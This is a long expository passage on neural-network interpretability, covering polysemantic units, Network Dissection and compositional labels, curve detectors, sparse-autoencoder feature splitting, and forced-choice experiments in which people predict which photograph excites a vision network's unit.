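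Units that respond to more than one thing fit the scheme worst. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet that marks both horses and dogs, and another in the same layer that marks white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these as generalisations of a concept, which is plausible for a white ellipsoid and a jet seen from a distance, but someone else might say that the first unit detects two different animals. The method records a single label either way, because it keeps only the highest-scoring concept for each unit. Later researchers let a label combine several concepts with "and", "or" and "not".

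## From 2017: polysemantic neurons and what counts as one feature

Network Dissection gives a unit one label, even if the unit clearly responds to two things. People can't judge whether a unit responds to one thing or two unless they see both, and the images that activate it most strongly often show only one. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responds to human faces and also to the faces of a cat and a lion. Its top nine images are all human faces, so an observer who saw only those would have labelled it "human face".

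### Several pictures for one unit

A single optimised picture can also hide some of a unit's responses, as it did for unit 143, the fur unit. *Feature Visualization* used an extra term, called a diversity term, to make several pictures of that unit differ from one another.

The term compares pictures by which channels of a layer fire together. For one picture, write lᵢ(p) for the response of channel i at position p. For every pair of channels, one computes

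Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ lᵢ(p) lⱼ(p)

which is large if channels i and j respond strongly at the same positions. These numbers form a table G that reflects a picture's textures and small parts but ignores where they are. The diversity term adds up the similarities between the tables of all pairs of pictures, a and b, with a minus sign in front:

C = − Σ (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

Each fraction is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and gets smaller the less they have in common. The search then raises C and the unit's activation at the same time.

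With the diversity term, optimisation produced four pictures with different curved shapes for unit 97 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a, and several kinds of ball for unit 9 in mixed5a. The essay treats both units as mostly coherent ideas. The polysemantic unit 55 yielded cats, foxes and cars, and the essay counts it among the "strange mixtures of ideas". But the diversity term doesn't distinguish variations on one idea, such as golf balls and footballs, from different ideas, such as cats and cars. It can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the pictures differ. The authors still decided by eye how many ideas the pictures showed.

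Their descriptions of unit 55 also changed. The 2017 list was cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Both lists have three items, but the later one omits foxes and counts cat faces and legs separately. Someone else could reasonably reduce either list to "animal" and "car" and count two. All these observers would agree that the unit responds to more than one thing, so the label "polysemantic" is more reliable here than any particular count.

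### Dog heads facing left and right

Olah and colleagues also traced how GoogLeNet builds the dog-head unit that they contrast with unit 55. Over three layers, the network has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each group inhibits the other. A later unit takes input from both groups and responds to either kind of head. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases".

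In Olah and colleagues' glossary, a unit is "multifaceted" if it responds to several different cases. It is also polysemantic if those cases are unrelated "latent variables", meaning hidden properties of the scene such as whether it contains a cat. The dog-head unit is multifaceted but not polysemantic. The wiring can't explain why it isn't polysemantic, because the network computes the two kinds of head separately and then joins them, and one might build a detector for "cat or car" the same way.

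A better reason is that the two kinds of head look alike. They are roughly mirror images with the same eyes, snout and fur, whereas a cat's face and the front of a car have no visible part in common. This is convincing for these two units, but some things resemble each other only partly. For example, the dog faces and rugs that Ruth and Karl disagreed about share little more than a texture.

One could also look at how later layers use the unit. If they treat left-facing and right-facing heads alike, that difference no longer affects the network's processing from that point on. But if they use other units to tell whether unit 55 is responding to a cat or a car, the difference still has an effect. This criterion has the advantage of depending on the network rather than the observer, but it may not give a single answer, because a difference may affect one later unit and not another. Klindt and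 colleagues instead define a feature pragmatically, by what human observers can discern in experiments.

### Dalmatian, dog or furry animal

Part of the difficulty is granularity, the level of detail used to describe a unit. Suppose a dataset has 400 photographs of furry animals, including 100 of dogs, 10 of which are dalmatians. A unit responds most strongly to the dalmatians, less to the other dogs, still less to the other furry animals, and not at all to anything else. The label with the highest intersection over union (IoU) depends on how strong a response must be to count.

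| Images that count as exciting the unit | IoU of "dalmatian" | IoU of "dog" | IoU of "furry animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| The top 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| The top 400 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Each of the three labels fits perfectly at one threshold and poorly at the others. Network Dissection selects one label by counting only the top 0.5% of activations, but a different cutoff could select another. For this unit, a description such as "responds to furry animals, especially dogs and above all dalmatians" would be more accurate than any one label. That description can be read as either one feature with a graded response or three nested features.

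A label can also name a whole object when the unit detects only a part of it. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* mentions a unit in layer mixed3b whose best match in Network Dissection's list was "cat". It seemed to the authors to detect left-pointing whiskers. If they are right, "cat" scores well only because whiskers are usually found on cats, and the label would fail on a cat whose whiskers are out of view.

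### "A or B"

The other part of the difficulty is disjunction, because one can describe any set of pictures by joining enough descriptions with "or". If a unit that responds to dog faces and rugs has one feature, "dog face or rug", then every unit has exactly one. Banning "or" doesn't help, because "dog" could be written as "dalmatian or poodle or terrier" and so on, and anyone who coined a word for "cat or car" could describe unit 55 without an "or".

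Some of these descriptions make different predictions. If Karl is right that the unit responds to fur, it should also respond to sheep, whereas a unit that responds only to dog faces and rugs should not. A general concept, unlike a list, covers cases that nobody had in mind when they chose it. Testing a unit on new kinds of image can therefore show that a list was really a concept, or that a supposed concept was only a list. These tests can't determine how much the items on a list must have in common before they count as one feature.

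### Labels with "and", "or" and "not"

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, explicitly allowed disjunctions. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, and kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU score. For each unit, they searched for a formula that combined up to ten of the 1,105 annotated concepts with "and", "or" and "not", instead of choosing a single concept.

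There are too many formulas to try them all. Three ways of adding a concept ("and", "or" and "and not") already give about 12 billion formulas with three different concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used a beam search, which starts with the best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. This may miss the best formula if that formula begins with a low-scoring combination. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) built a search that always finds the best formula under the usual restrictions. They showed that 10–40% of earlier beam-search results were not the best when they involved overlapping concepts.

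The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised this to 0.17 by adding pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excluding football fields and railings. Although this formula is longer than the original label, it suggests a simpler idea, sports grounds.

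But a rise in IoU was almost guaranteed. A higher limit on length still allows every shorter formula, so the best available score can't fall. And it takes surprisingly little for an extra concept to help. Suppose a formula shares I pixels with the unit's mask, and their union has U pixels. Adding "or B" brings in h pixels of the mask that the formula had missed, along with e pixels outside the mask. The mask's pixels were already in the union, so the new score is

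(I + h) / (U + e)

which is higher than I/U whenever h/e is greater than I/U. At the average starting score of 0.059, one extra hit is enough to make up for 16 extra misses. B can't be completely arbitrary, since a concept unrelated to the unit would bring about 199 misses for every hit. But nothing in the calculation requires B to have anything to do with the concepts already in the formula.

In the small dataset used earlier to explain IoU, "dog" scored 20/100 = 0.20, and the unit's mask also covered 10 pixels of a rug. If the rug has 40 pixels in all, "dog or rug" scores 30/130 = 0.23. If the rug were instead a car bonnet of the same size, and the mask again covered 10 of its pixels, "dog or bonnet" would also score 0.23. Many people would say that the unit has one feature in the first case and two in the second, but the IoU is the same. If the list of concepts had included "fur", and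 "fur" had covered exactly the dogs and the rug, that concept alone would also have scored 0.23.

Mu and Andreas therefore still had to judge by eye. They inspected 128 randomly chosen units along with their formulas, and found that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. They divided the 88 meaningful units into three groups. In 50, the words in the formula were clearly related, as in a formula about towers or bathrooms. Ten had formulas that described a specialised version of a concept, such as "(water or river) and not blue". In the remaining 28, the words were not obviously related, but the researchers thought the pictures had something in common. For example, they concluded that a unit with the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape" detected vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label.

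The number of units counted as polysemantic depends heavily on the judge. If Mu and Andreas had gone by the words alone, they would have included these 28 units, for a total of 68 out of 128, or 53% instead of 31%. Their reading of the rails is plausible, and a good example of a person seeing a common feature that the words missed. But people who look for something in common among a few pictures will often find it, as Szegedy and colleagues showed with random directions.

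The formulas helped to predict the network's behaviour. According to its formula, one unit that contributes strongly to the answer "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This suggests that igloos drive the unit, and it is better evidence than a high IoU because it tests the formula on a picture that nobody would find in the dataset. It is still unclear whether igloos and clean rooms are two features or one, perhaps bright white surfaces.

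### A vocabulary chosen by the user

Mu and Andreas could fix the missing label for rails only by having people annotate rails throughout the dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) avoid this in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. The user lists concepts, optionally grouped by level of detail, and the images are annotated by a segmentation model that can mark the pixels belonging to any concept described in words. The search for formulas then runs as before. A user who sees that a concept is missing can add it and run the search again. For one unit, the dataset's closest label had been "trade name", but the researchers thought the pictures showed shop windows. Adding that concept led to a formula with a higher IoU.

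Replacing human annotators with a segmentation model made little difference to the scores. For a scene network with 512 units, the average IoU in the strongest of five ranges of activation was 0.079 with the model's annotations and 0.070 with human ones. In the same range, however, the two methods agreed on only 56% of the concepts in their explanations, so two explanations can fit about equally well and still name different things. Some differences were errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. More often the two labels named similar things, such as "CD player" and "video player".

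La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. One of the methods they tested on a network that identifies bird species used a fixed list of everyday concepts and often returned labels such as "bird" or "animal". It received the highest rating for alignment, meaning that the concepts appeared in the highlighted images, with 3.83 against 3.32 for the open vocabulary. But it scored only 2.59 for relevance to the task, against 4.30. As in the test of Network Dissection's labels, a label that is too broad can still rate highly when people judge only whether it fits the images.

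The method can also explain the same unit at several levels. One unit in the bird network appears to recognise certain species and colours when the list contains species, colours and shapes, and parts of those birds when the list contains body parts. The researchers see this as an advantage, and it is useful for exploring a unit, but it means that the person who writes the list determines how many features the unit appears to have.

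### Many tests of one unit

Researchers can also study a few units so thoroughly that it hardly matters which terms they use. Olah and colleagues defended this kind of work against the complaint that it is too qualitative to be science. They point out that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that microscopes were neglected for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published his drawings. They also argue that claims about small groups of connected units are falsifiable, because someone who understands the connections should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. The microscope comparison shows that careful observation can lead to important discoveries, but it is less helpful when two careful observers see different things.

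*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) came closest to answering this worry. It separated four claims that "this unit detects curves" can combine: curves cause the response, rather than merely accompanying whatever causes it; the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; the unit is pure, with no meaningful second function; and the units of the family together cover all orientations.

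To test the purity of unit 379 in layer mixed3b, the researchers sampled over 800 images from every level of its activation. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted the images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing the wrong way. The strongest responses came almost entirely from curves, but strong responses are rare, so the researchers measured how much each kind of image contributed to the unit's average activation. For example, if a unit reaches 50 on a tenth of all images and 1,000 on one image in a thousand, the weak responses contribute 5 to the average and the strong ones 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activation.

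The other 45% could count against purity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute it to noisy images and labelling errors, with some evidence. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and found it hard to judge faint curves. When the researchers made pictures of what had excited the unit in such images, many contained subtle curves he had missed. But they made these pictures from the responses of units in the previous layer, weighted by their connections to the curve detector. Since the main inputs to curve detectors are simpler curve and line detectors, such pictures will tend to show curves. Also, if every image that excited the unit without a visible curve were assumed to contain a hidden one, it would be hard to find a counterexample.

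Drawn stimuli provide firmer evidence, because the researcher knows what is in them. Simple drawings of curves excited some units up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. Together with the evidence from rotated photographs and hand-set weights, these results are strong evidence that these units mainly detect curves. But the study covered one family of ten units and took months, though the researchers had expected it to take a week.

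Interpreting units still required judgement after all this work. Unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles, which looked like a confusing second function. In photographs, it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues concluded that "a detector for tilted circles" was a better description, and offered the unit as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. A unit can therefore look polysemantic just because nobody has thought of the right description yet.

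### The demand for falsifiable claims

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warned that looking at pictures can act as a "Rorschach test" that reinforces a researcher's biases. They objected mainly to researchers stopping at intuition. As an example, they took a vague claim and strengthened it step by step. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function can't be tested, because nobody knows what would count against it. A prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak. A better prediction is that removing them will reduce accuracy. The strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will harm recognition of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes an alternative hypothesis that can be tested the same way. If the network relies more on directions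 that combine several units, removing those directions should do more harm.

They count *Zoom In* among the works whose claims rest solely on visualisation or other qualitative properties. This criticism is harsh, given the paper's use of artificial curves and hand-set weights, but it is fairer for the many units that researchers have named at a glance.

Leavitt and Morcos also questioned whether nameable units matter at all. In an earlier experiment, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a unit to respond much more to some classes of image than to others. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. So when a unit responds mainly to one class, that is poor evidence that the network needs it to. The result doesn't show that curve detectors are useless, because curves aren't one of the image classes.

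When we apply their advice to counting features, the claim that "these responses are unrelated" is as vague as "foundation". Researchers can make it testable by replacing it with a prediction, such as that sheep will excite the unit, or that removing the unit will harm the recognition of both cats and cars. Testing such predictions can settle many disagreements about what a unit does, but Ruth and Karl could agree on every result and still disagree over whether to call it one feature. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that later work on causes and mechanisms comes closer to the standard that Leavitt and Morcos set, but that a properly falsifiable claim about a fault in a network needs a stable causal unit, which current methods struggle to provide.

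### Features that split

The evidence from language models is against the hope that a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary would list the network's own features, with their number fixed by the network. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer of a small language model. A dictionary with 512 directions had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 directions had three: one mostly for the letters in such strings, one for the digits, and one for strings that encoded ordinary text. This effect, which they called feature splitting, is the same problem as that of the dalmatian and the dog, except that the size of the dictionary sets the level of detail.

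Splitting would be harmless if it eventually stopped at the smallest pieces. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries arrive at a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They inserted directions from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and found that some added new information, so the smaller one was incomplete. They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. Many of these broke down into more general ones, which showed that large dictionaries contain entries that are themselves combinations. A direction for Einstein, for example, combined "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for other methods or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

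In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) make that choice part of the definition. They start from a set of concepts at a stated level of detail and ask whether each direction in the dictionary stands for exactly one concept and each concept has exactly one direction. They also require that only a few directions are active for any input, so that a person can follow the explanation. They call a dictionary that meets these conditions an atomic interpretable unit basis, where "atomic" means only that the explanation doesn't divide the units further.

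Suppose a dictionary has separate directions for dalmatians, poodles, rugs and cars. If the chosen concepts are "dog", "rug" and "car", it has one direction too many, because two stand for dogs. If the concepts are "dalmatian", "poodle", "rug" and "car", it is perfect. A dictionary with a single direction for all dogs would be perfect for the first set of concepts and have one direction too few for the second. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the framework gives a definite count only after someone has chosen the concepts. They add that nobody can list all the concepts for a language model, so in practice one has to test whether a written explanation predicts when a direction is active. The result then also depends on the test data and on the models that write and judge the explanations.

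Their other proposal concerns how to combine the verdicts on single directions into a score for the whole dictionary. A plain average gives a direction that is hardly ever active the same weight as one that takes part in nearly every explanation. Zhang and Wang therefore measure dominance, which is a direction's share of all the activation on an input x:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(x)|

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of direction i. If three directions are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The DAME score (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation) takes this into account when it assesses whether directions are monosemantic.

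Across hundreds of dictionaries for language models, each with thousands of directions, the ten most frequently active directions typically supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some dictionaries over 30%. The most dominant directions were also harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of others, so a dictionary can look monosemantic on average and still fail in the directions people use most. Making a dictionary sparser may not help. In GPT-2 Small, greater sparsity went with greater dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of dictionary size and design. Zhang and Wang therefore question whether demanding more sparsity divides activations into finer features, or mainly suppresses the weaker directions so that a few dominant ones supply more of the activation.

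## 2020 to 2023: forced-choice experiments that test prediction instead of opinion

In 2020, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, built an experiment that tested whether people who had seen a unit's pictures could predict how the unit would respond to new images, rather than asking them what they thought the pictures showed. Ruth and Karl could argue for years over whether a unit detects dog faces or fur, and whether it responds to one feature or two. But if they are shown new photographs of a poodle and a bowl of soup and asked which excites the unit more, both will pick the poodle, and anyone who can run the network can check the answer.

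In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed forward simulation, a test in which a person gets an input and an explanation and tries to predict what the model will do. Other researchers had used such tests on explanations of a network's final answers, but Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues believed their 2020 paper, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, was the first to use one on units in the intermediate layers.

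### One trial

Borowski and colleagues used GoogLeNet and treated each channel, averaged over the image, as one unit. In a typical trial, a participant saw nine reference images on one side of the screen that strongly activated a unit, and nine on the other side that activated it least. Between them were two query photographs, one that also activated the unit strongly and one from among the photographs that activated it least. The participant had to pick the one that activated the unit more strongly by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to it, where the number indicated their confidence. There was no time limit. The program recorded the response time and then showed the correct answer.

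Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice, because the participant must pick one of two options even when unsure. Participants didn't need to know what a unit was. The researchers told those without a technical background that a computer program had favourite and non-favourite images, and asked them which of the two photographs would be another favourite.

The query images were always photographs. The references were photographs in some trials, and in others they were synthetic images that the researchers had made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. A third group of trials had no references.

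To choose the photographs, Borowski and colleagues ranked the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set by how strongly they activated each unit. The weaker query came from the bottom 20 and the stronger one from ranks 91 to 110, so fewer than one photograph in 450 activated the unit more strongly than the stronger query. The researchers deliberately made the task this easy to find out how well people could do with these pictures under the best conditions, and they describe their results as an upper bound.

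### Natural photographs against synthetic images

The first experiment tested ten people familiar with convolutional networks on 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% (±4 percentage points) of trials with synthetic references and 92% (±2) with natural ones, where the margins are two standard errors. With natural references, participants were also more confident and, on correct trials, answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, their accuracy was close to 50%, so they could not reliably tell the answer from the query images alone.

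Because guessing is right half the time, these percentages make the two kinds of picture look more alike than they are. Suppose a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest. Their accuracy is then

p = k + (1 − k)/2

which gives k = 2p − 1. On this simple model, participants knew the answer in 84% of trials with natural references and in 64% with synthetic ones. The model assumes that people without useful information score exactly 50%, although Colin and colleagues later found that they can do better than that in this task. A more cautious approach is to subtract the accuracy that people achieve without an explanation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends under the name "explanation utility". By that measure, natural references were worth about 42 points and synthetic ones about 32.

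Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them. In a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, they varied the number of references and whether participants also saw the least activating images.

| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly activating and nine least activating | 91% | 72% |

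(The paper's abstract gives 65% instead of 64%.) Natural references were better in all four arrangements the researchers tried, and the extra images helped much more when they were photographs. The second row of the table repeats the conditions of the first experiment. The score for natural references hardly changed, but the score for synthetic ones was ten points lower. Part of the drop may come from the choice of units, because nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were chosen because they were easy to interpret. But even if participants had been right about those nine every time, they would have scored about 78% on the others, so those nine can't explain the whole drop. Synthetic images evidently help with some units much more than with others, so their average score depends more on which units a researcher tests.

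Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues repeated the task in a larger online test, with 260 crowd workers and a subset of the original units, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). As in the original experiment, workers who saw natural references scored higher (84%) than those who saw synthetic ones (65%).

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the queries are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. This is a good reply if the aim is prediction, but a participant can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who thinks a bird detector responds to branches will still choose correctly when the next bird is on a branch. Synthetic images are supposed to prevent this mistake, so the 2021 study also covered parts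 of the photographs and asked people to predict the effect on the unit.

The synthetic reference images also produced activations about ten times as high as those from the photographs that activated a unit most, so they may show what the unit does far outside its normal range. Borowski and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by stopping the optimisation when the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable.

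### Experts, lay people and hand-picked units

Ten of the 23 participants in the second experiment were experts. The researchers had expected them to do better than the lay participants, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points. Still, a task that lay people can do about as well as experts is suitable for crowd workers, which made much larger experiments possible.

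The first experiment also addressed the old complaint that authors show only their clearest units. Borowski and colleagues compared 36 randomly chosen units with nine hand-picked ones, most of them from the examples that accompany *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant for natural references (p = 0.59) or synthetic ones (p = 0.18) separately, but it was significant in an analysis that combined the two (p = 0.035). The researchers conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small.

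This is reassuring about only one use of published examples. They make units look easy to name, but choosing between two extreme photographs doesn't test naming. A person can match a poodle to a row of furry things without being able to say what the row has in common, so the units that people find easiest to name may be no easier than others in the choice task.

### Accuracy and the feeling of understanding

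Borowski and colleagues also collected opinions, separately from the main task. Participants saw synthetic images and strongly activating photographs for the same unit, and rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as an explanation of the photographs on a slider from −100 to +100. Everyone rated the same three units, which the researchers took from the hand-picked examples so that the ratings could be as high as possible.

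The average was neutral, but individual ratings of the same pictures varied greatly. The 23 participants in the second experiment gave ratings before and after the main task, and their average rose significantly for only one of the three units, and only slightly. If the researchers had measured interpretability by asking a few people whether the pictures made sense, the result would have depended heavily on whom they asked.

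In interviews afterwards, participants said they had looked for colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations, small structures and small objects, and most had changed their approach during the experiment. Some found the synthetic images exhausting to understand. Four said that their first gut feeling about the reference images was more reliable. Several stressed that the least activating images were useful, because they could sometimes recognise the weaker query and choose the other one. Participants can do this without knowing what the unit responds to, as long as they know what it doesn't respond to.

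Borowski and colleagues also looked through the trials. Units for which every participant answered correctly seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, while the reference images for difficult units tended to be diverse or to match no familiar concept. But correct answers often surprised the researchers, who could not explain how participants had found them. Someone judging by eye would have called some of these units uninterpretable, even though participants could predict their responses.

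The larger study of 2023 also found the opposite. When participants saw natural references, their more confident answers were more often correct for almost every network, but with synthetic references this was true of two networks at most. People who felt sure they understood a synthetic image were therefore usually no more likely to be right than those who felt unsure.

### A right answer without a label

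The forced-choice task removes several judgements that earlier methods left to people. The network's activations determine which answer is right, so researchers don't have to decide whose reading of the pictures to trust. Unlike Network Dissection, the task needs no vocabulary. A participant can recognise another curve without naming it, and people who disagree about the right word for a unit can still give the same answers.

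Forced-choice experiments also don't require anyone to decide how many features a unit has. If the references for GoogLeNet's unit 55 include both cats and cars, a participant can learn to choose any photograph that shows either. The unit would then get a high score despite being polysemantic, because the score measures how predictable a unit is.

Participants don't state what they think the unit detects, so a correct answer can't show whether they have understood it. If Ruth thinks it detects dog faces, Karl thinks fur, and a third person thinks the colour brown, all three will choose the poodle over the soup and be marked correct. If every trial is this easy, they will all appear to understand the unit perfectly, although at least two of them are wrong. To find out who is right, the experimenter would have to show them a photograph of something like a brown leather sofa or a white sheep,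 and the procedure for choosing queries doesn't guarantee that one will appear.

Before testing anyone, Borowski and colleagues had to choose the dataset, the number and kind of references, and the strength of the queries. Their results show that the number and kind of references affect the score. For one unit, four of ten participants were right with synthetic references, but nine of ten were right with natural ones. For another unit, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers are a small sample, but whether either unit seemed easy or difficult depended on which kind of reference participants saw.

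### Nine networks and no gain from scale

In 2023 Roland Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel of the Tübingen group worked with Thomas Klein to compare whole networks using the same task. Vision models had by then become much larger than GoogLeNet, and there were reasons to expect their units to be easier to interpret. Models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, possibly because they rely on more human-like features. A larger model also has more units, so fewer of them may have to represent several features at once.

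Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable connections, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected from the web. They included several convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One network was a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it.

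For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random, picking a layer first and then a unit within it so that later layers, which tend to have more units, would not dominate. Each crowd worker completed 40 trials, plus practice trials and five catch trials with obvious answers. Thirty people gave answers for each unit. The researchers excluded workers who failed the catch trials, rushed, took very long, or nearly always chose the photograph in the same position.

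With natural references, people were right in about 80% of trials for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. People did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but more accurate networks were not more interpretable. With synthetic references, they tended to be less interpretable.

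This is good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it can't exclude a small one. The researchers chose the number of units with a difference of ten percentage points in mind, which they regarded as practically relevant. The comparison also changed the training task along with the amount of data. The networks trained on 400 million images had mostly learned by matching images to captions, whereas ResNet-50 had learned to assign ImageNet's classes. A disadvantage of learning from captions might have cancelled any benefit from more data.

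The results are also limited to the networks available at the time. The researchers could not test the largest vision model because its developers had not released it. They thought such a model was unlikely to change the conclusions, but they were extrapolating from networks with fewer than 100 million connections.

Natural references again worked better than synthetic ones for every network tested with both. The robust version of ResNet-50 did better with synthetic references than all the others except GoogLeNet, as some had predicted, but people still learned far more from its natural references. Units that were easy with one kind of reference were not reliably easy with the other.

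Although the experiment had objectively right answers, Zimmermann and colleagues still had to judge whether the synthetic images were good enough to use. Earlier researchers had tuned the method for making these images to GoogLeNet, and the same settings worked badly on other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore wrote a program that set the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit, searching for the largest value at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph. This rule treats networks alike, but the researchers had decided by eye that fixed settings were inadequate. They left synthetic images out of the tests of vision transformers, partly because the existing method produced unintelligible images once they removed a step that they considered unjustified.

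### A dataset of human answers

The researchers published their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI). The dataset contains 133,310 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks. The rest are included but marked as rejected, over 10,000 of them only because the worker had already taken part. Each response records the participant's choice, confidence and reaction time, and the dataset also includes the images from the trials.

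Scores varied much more between units than between networks, so the researchers looked for properties that might predict which units people would find easy. They expected units to be easier if their activations were concentrated in a small part of the image, or if they responded to few images. Neither property predicted the scores well. A unit's depth didn't either in most networks, although units in later layers were clearly easier in the two networks trained on captions.

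Some of the variation between units is noise. If people have an 80% chance of being right about a unit, 30 answers will usually give a score between about 65% and 95%. The data are therefore better for comparing groups of units than for ranking individual ones.

More answers would reduce the noise, but they are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released IMI partly to help others develop automated measures that match human results.

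### Harder queries

A score of 80% may overstate how well people understand most units, because the queries in the main experiment were extreme even by the standards of 2020. The stronger query typically ranked between 181st and 200th among more than a million training photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with less extreme queries for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captions.

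They kept the reference images the same and took the stronger query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. As they lowered the stronger query's percentile, they raised the weaker query from the bottom of the range in the same way, which narrowed the gap between the two activations.

Accuracy with natural references fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic references it was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test them with less extreme queries. They describe the first step as only a slight increase in difficulty, though it is large in terms of rank, since nearly 13,000 training photographs lie above the 99th percentile. Even so, a photograph at that level excites the unit more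 than about 99% of the others do, and people who had studied eighteen synthetic images, nine for each end of the unit's range, could hardly tell it from one that excites the unit very little.

The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded very strongly to one kind of image and moderately to another, because references from the top of the range would give no information about the moderate responses. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by plotting the activations of 15 randomly chosen units. They argued that two distinct kinds of response should produce a separate peak at the high end. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, and concluded that the queries and references probably reflected the same behaviour.

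This check has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in the harder experiment. A smooth distribution can also hide several kinds of response. If a unit's activations range from 5 to 10 for dog faces and from 3 to 8 for car bonnets, the combined distribution may well have a single peak. The photographs with the highest activations would still all be dogs, while many of those with lower activations would be cars. A participant who had seen only the dogs would have no reason to choose a car.

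But if this is why the harder task is difficult, that is a reason to use it. Researchers who label a unit from its top images usually want the label to apply to its other responses too, and the harder queries test whether it does. They can also separate explanations that the easy queries can't. When the choice is between a tweed jacket and a bowl of soup, Karl's idea of fur or rough fabric may still help him, while Ruth's idea of dog faces leaves her guessing.

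Some of the drop may come from the similarity of the query photographs. As the queries get closer in activation, the visible difference between them may become so small that even someone with a perfect description of the unit might struggle to see which photograph has slightly more of the feature. The experiment does not show how much of the drop comes from this and how much from poor explanations. A comparison with people who had seen references from the same percentile as the queries would help to separate the two causes.

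### Interpretable at what difficulty?

The score in these experiments is often treated as a property of the unit, but it is really the probability of a correct answer for a particular unit u, set of references R and query difficulty d:

s(u, R, d) = P(correct answer | u, R, d)

Changing R or d changes the score, although the network stays exactly the same. Suppose researchers call a unit interpretable if people are right at least 80% of the time, and get these results for two hypothetical units with natural references:

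| Query images | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Most extreme | 95% | 85% |
| 99th percentile | 70% | 80% |
| 95th percentile | 55% | 70% |

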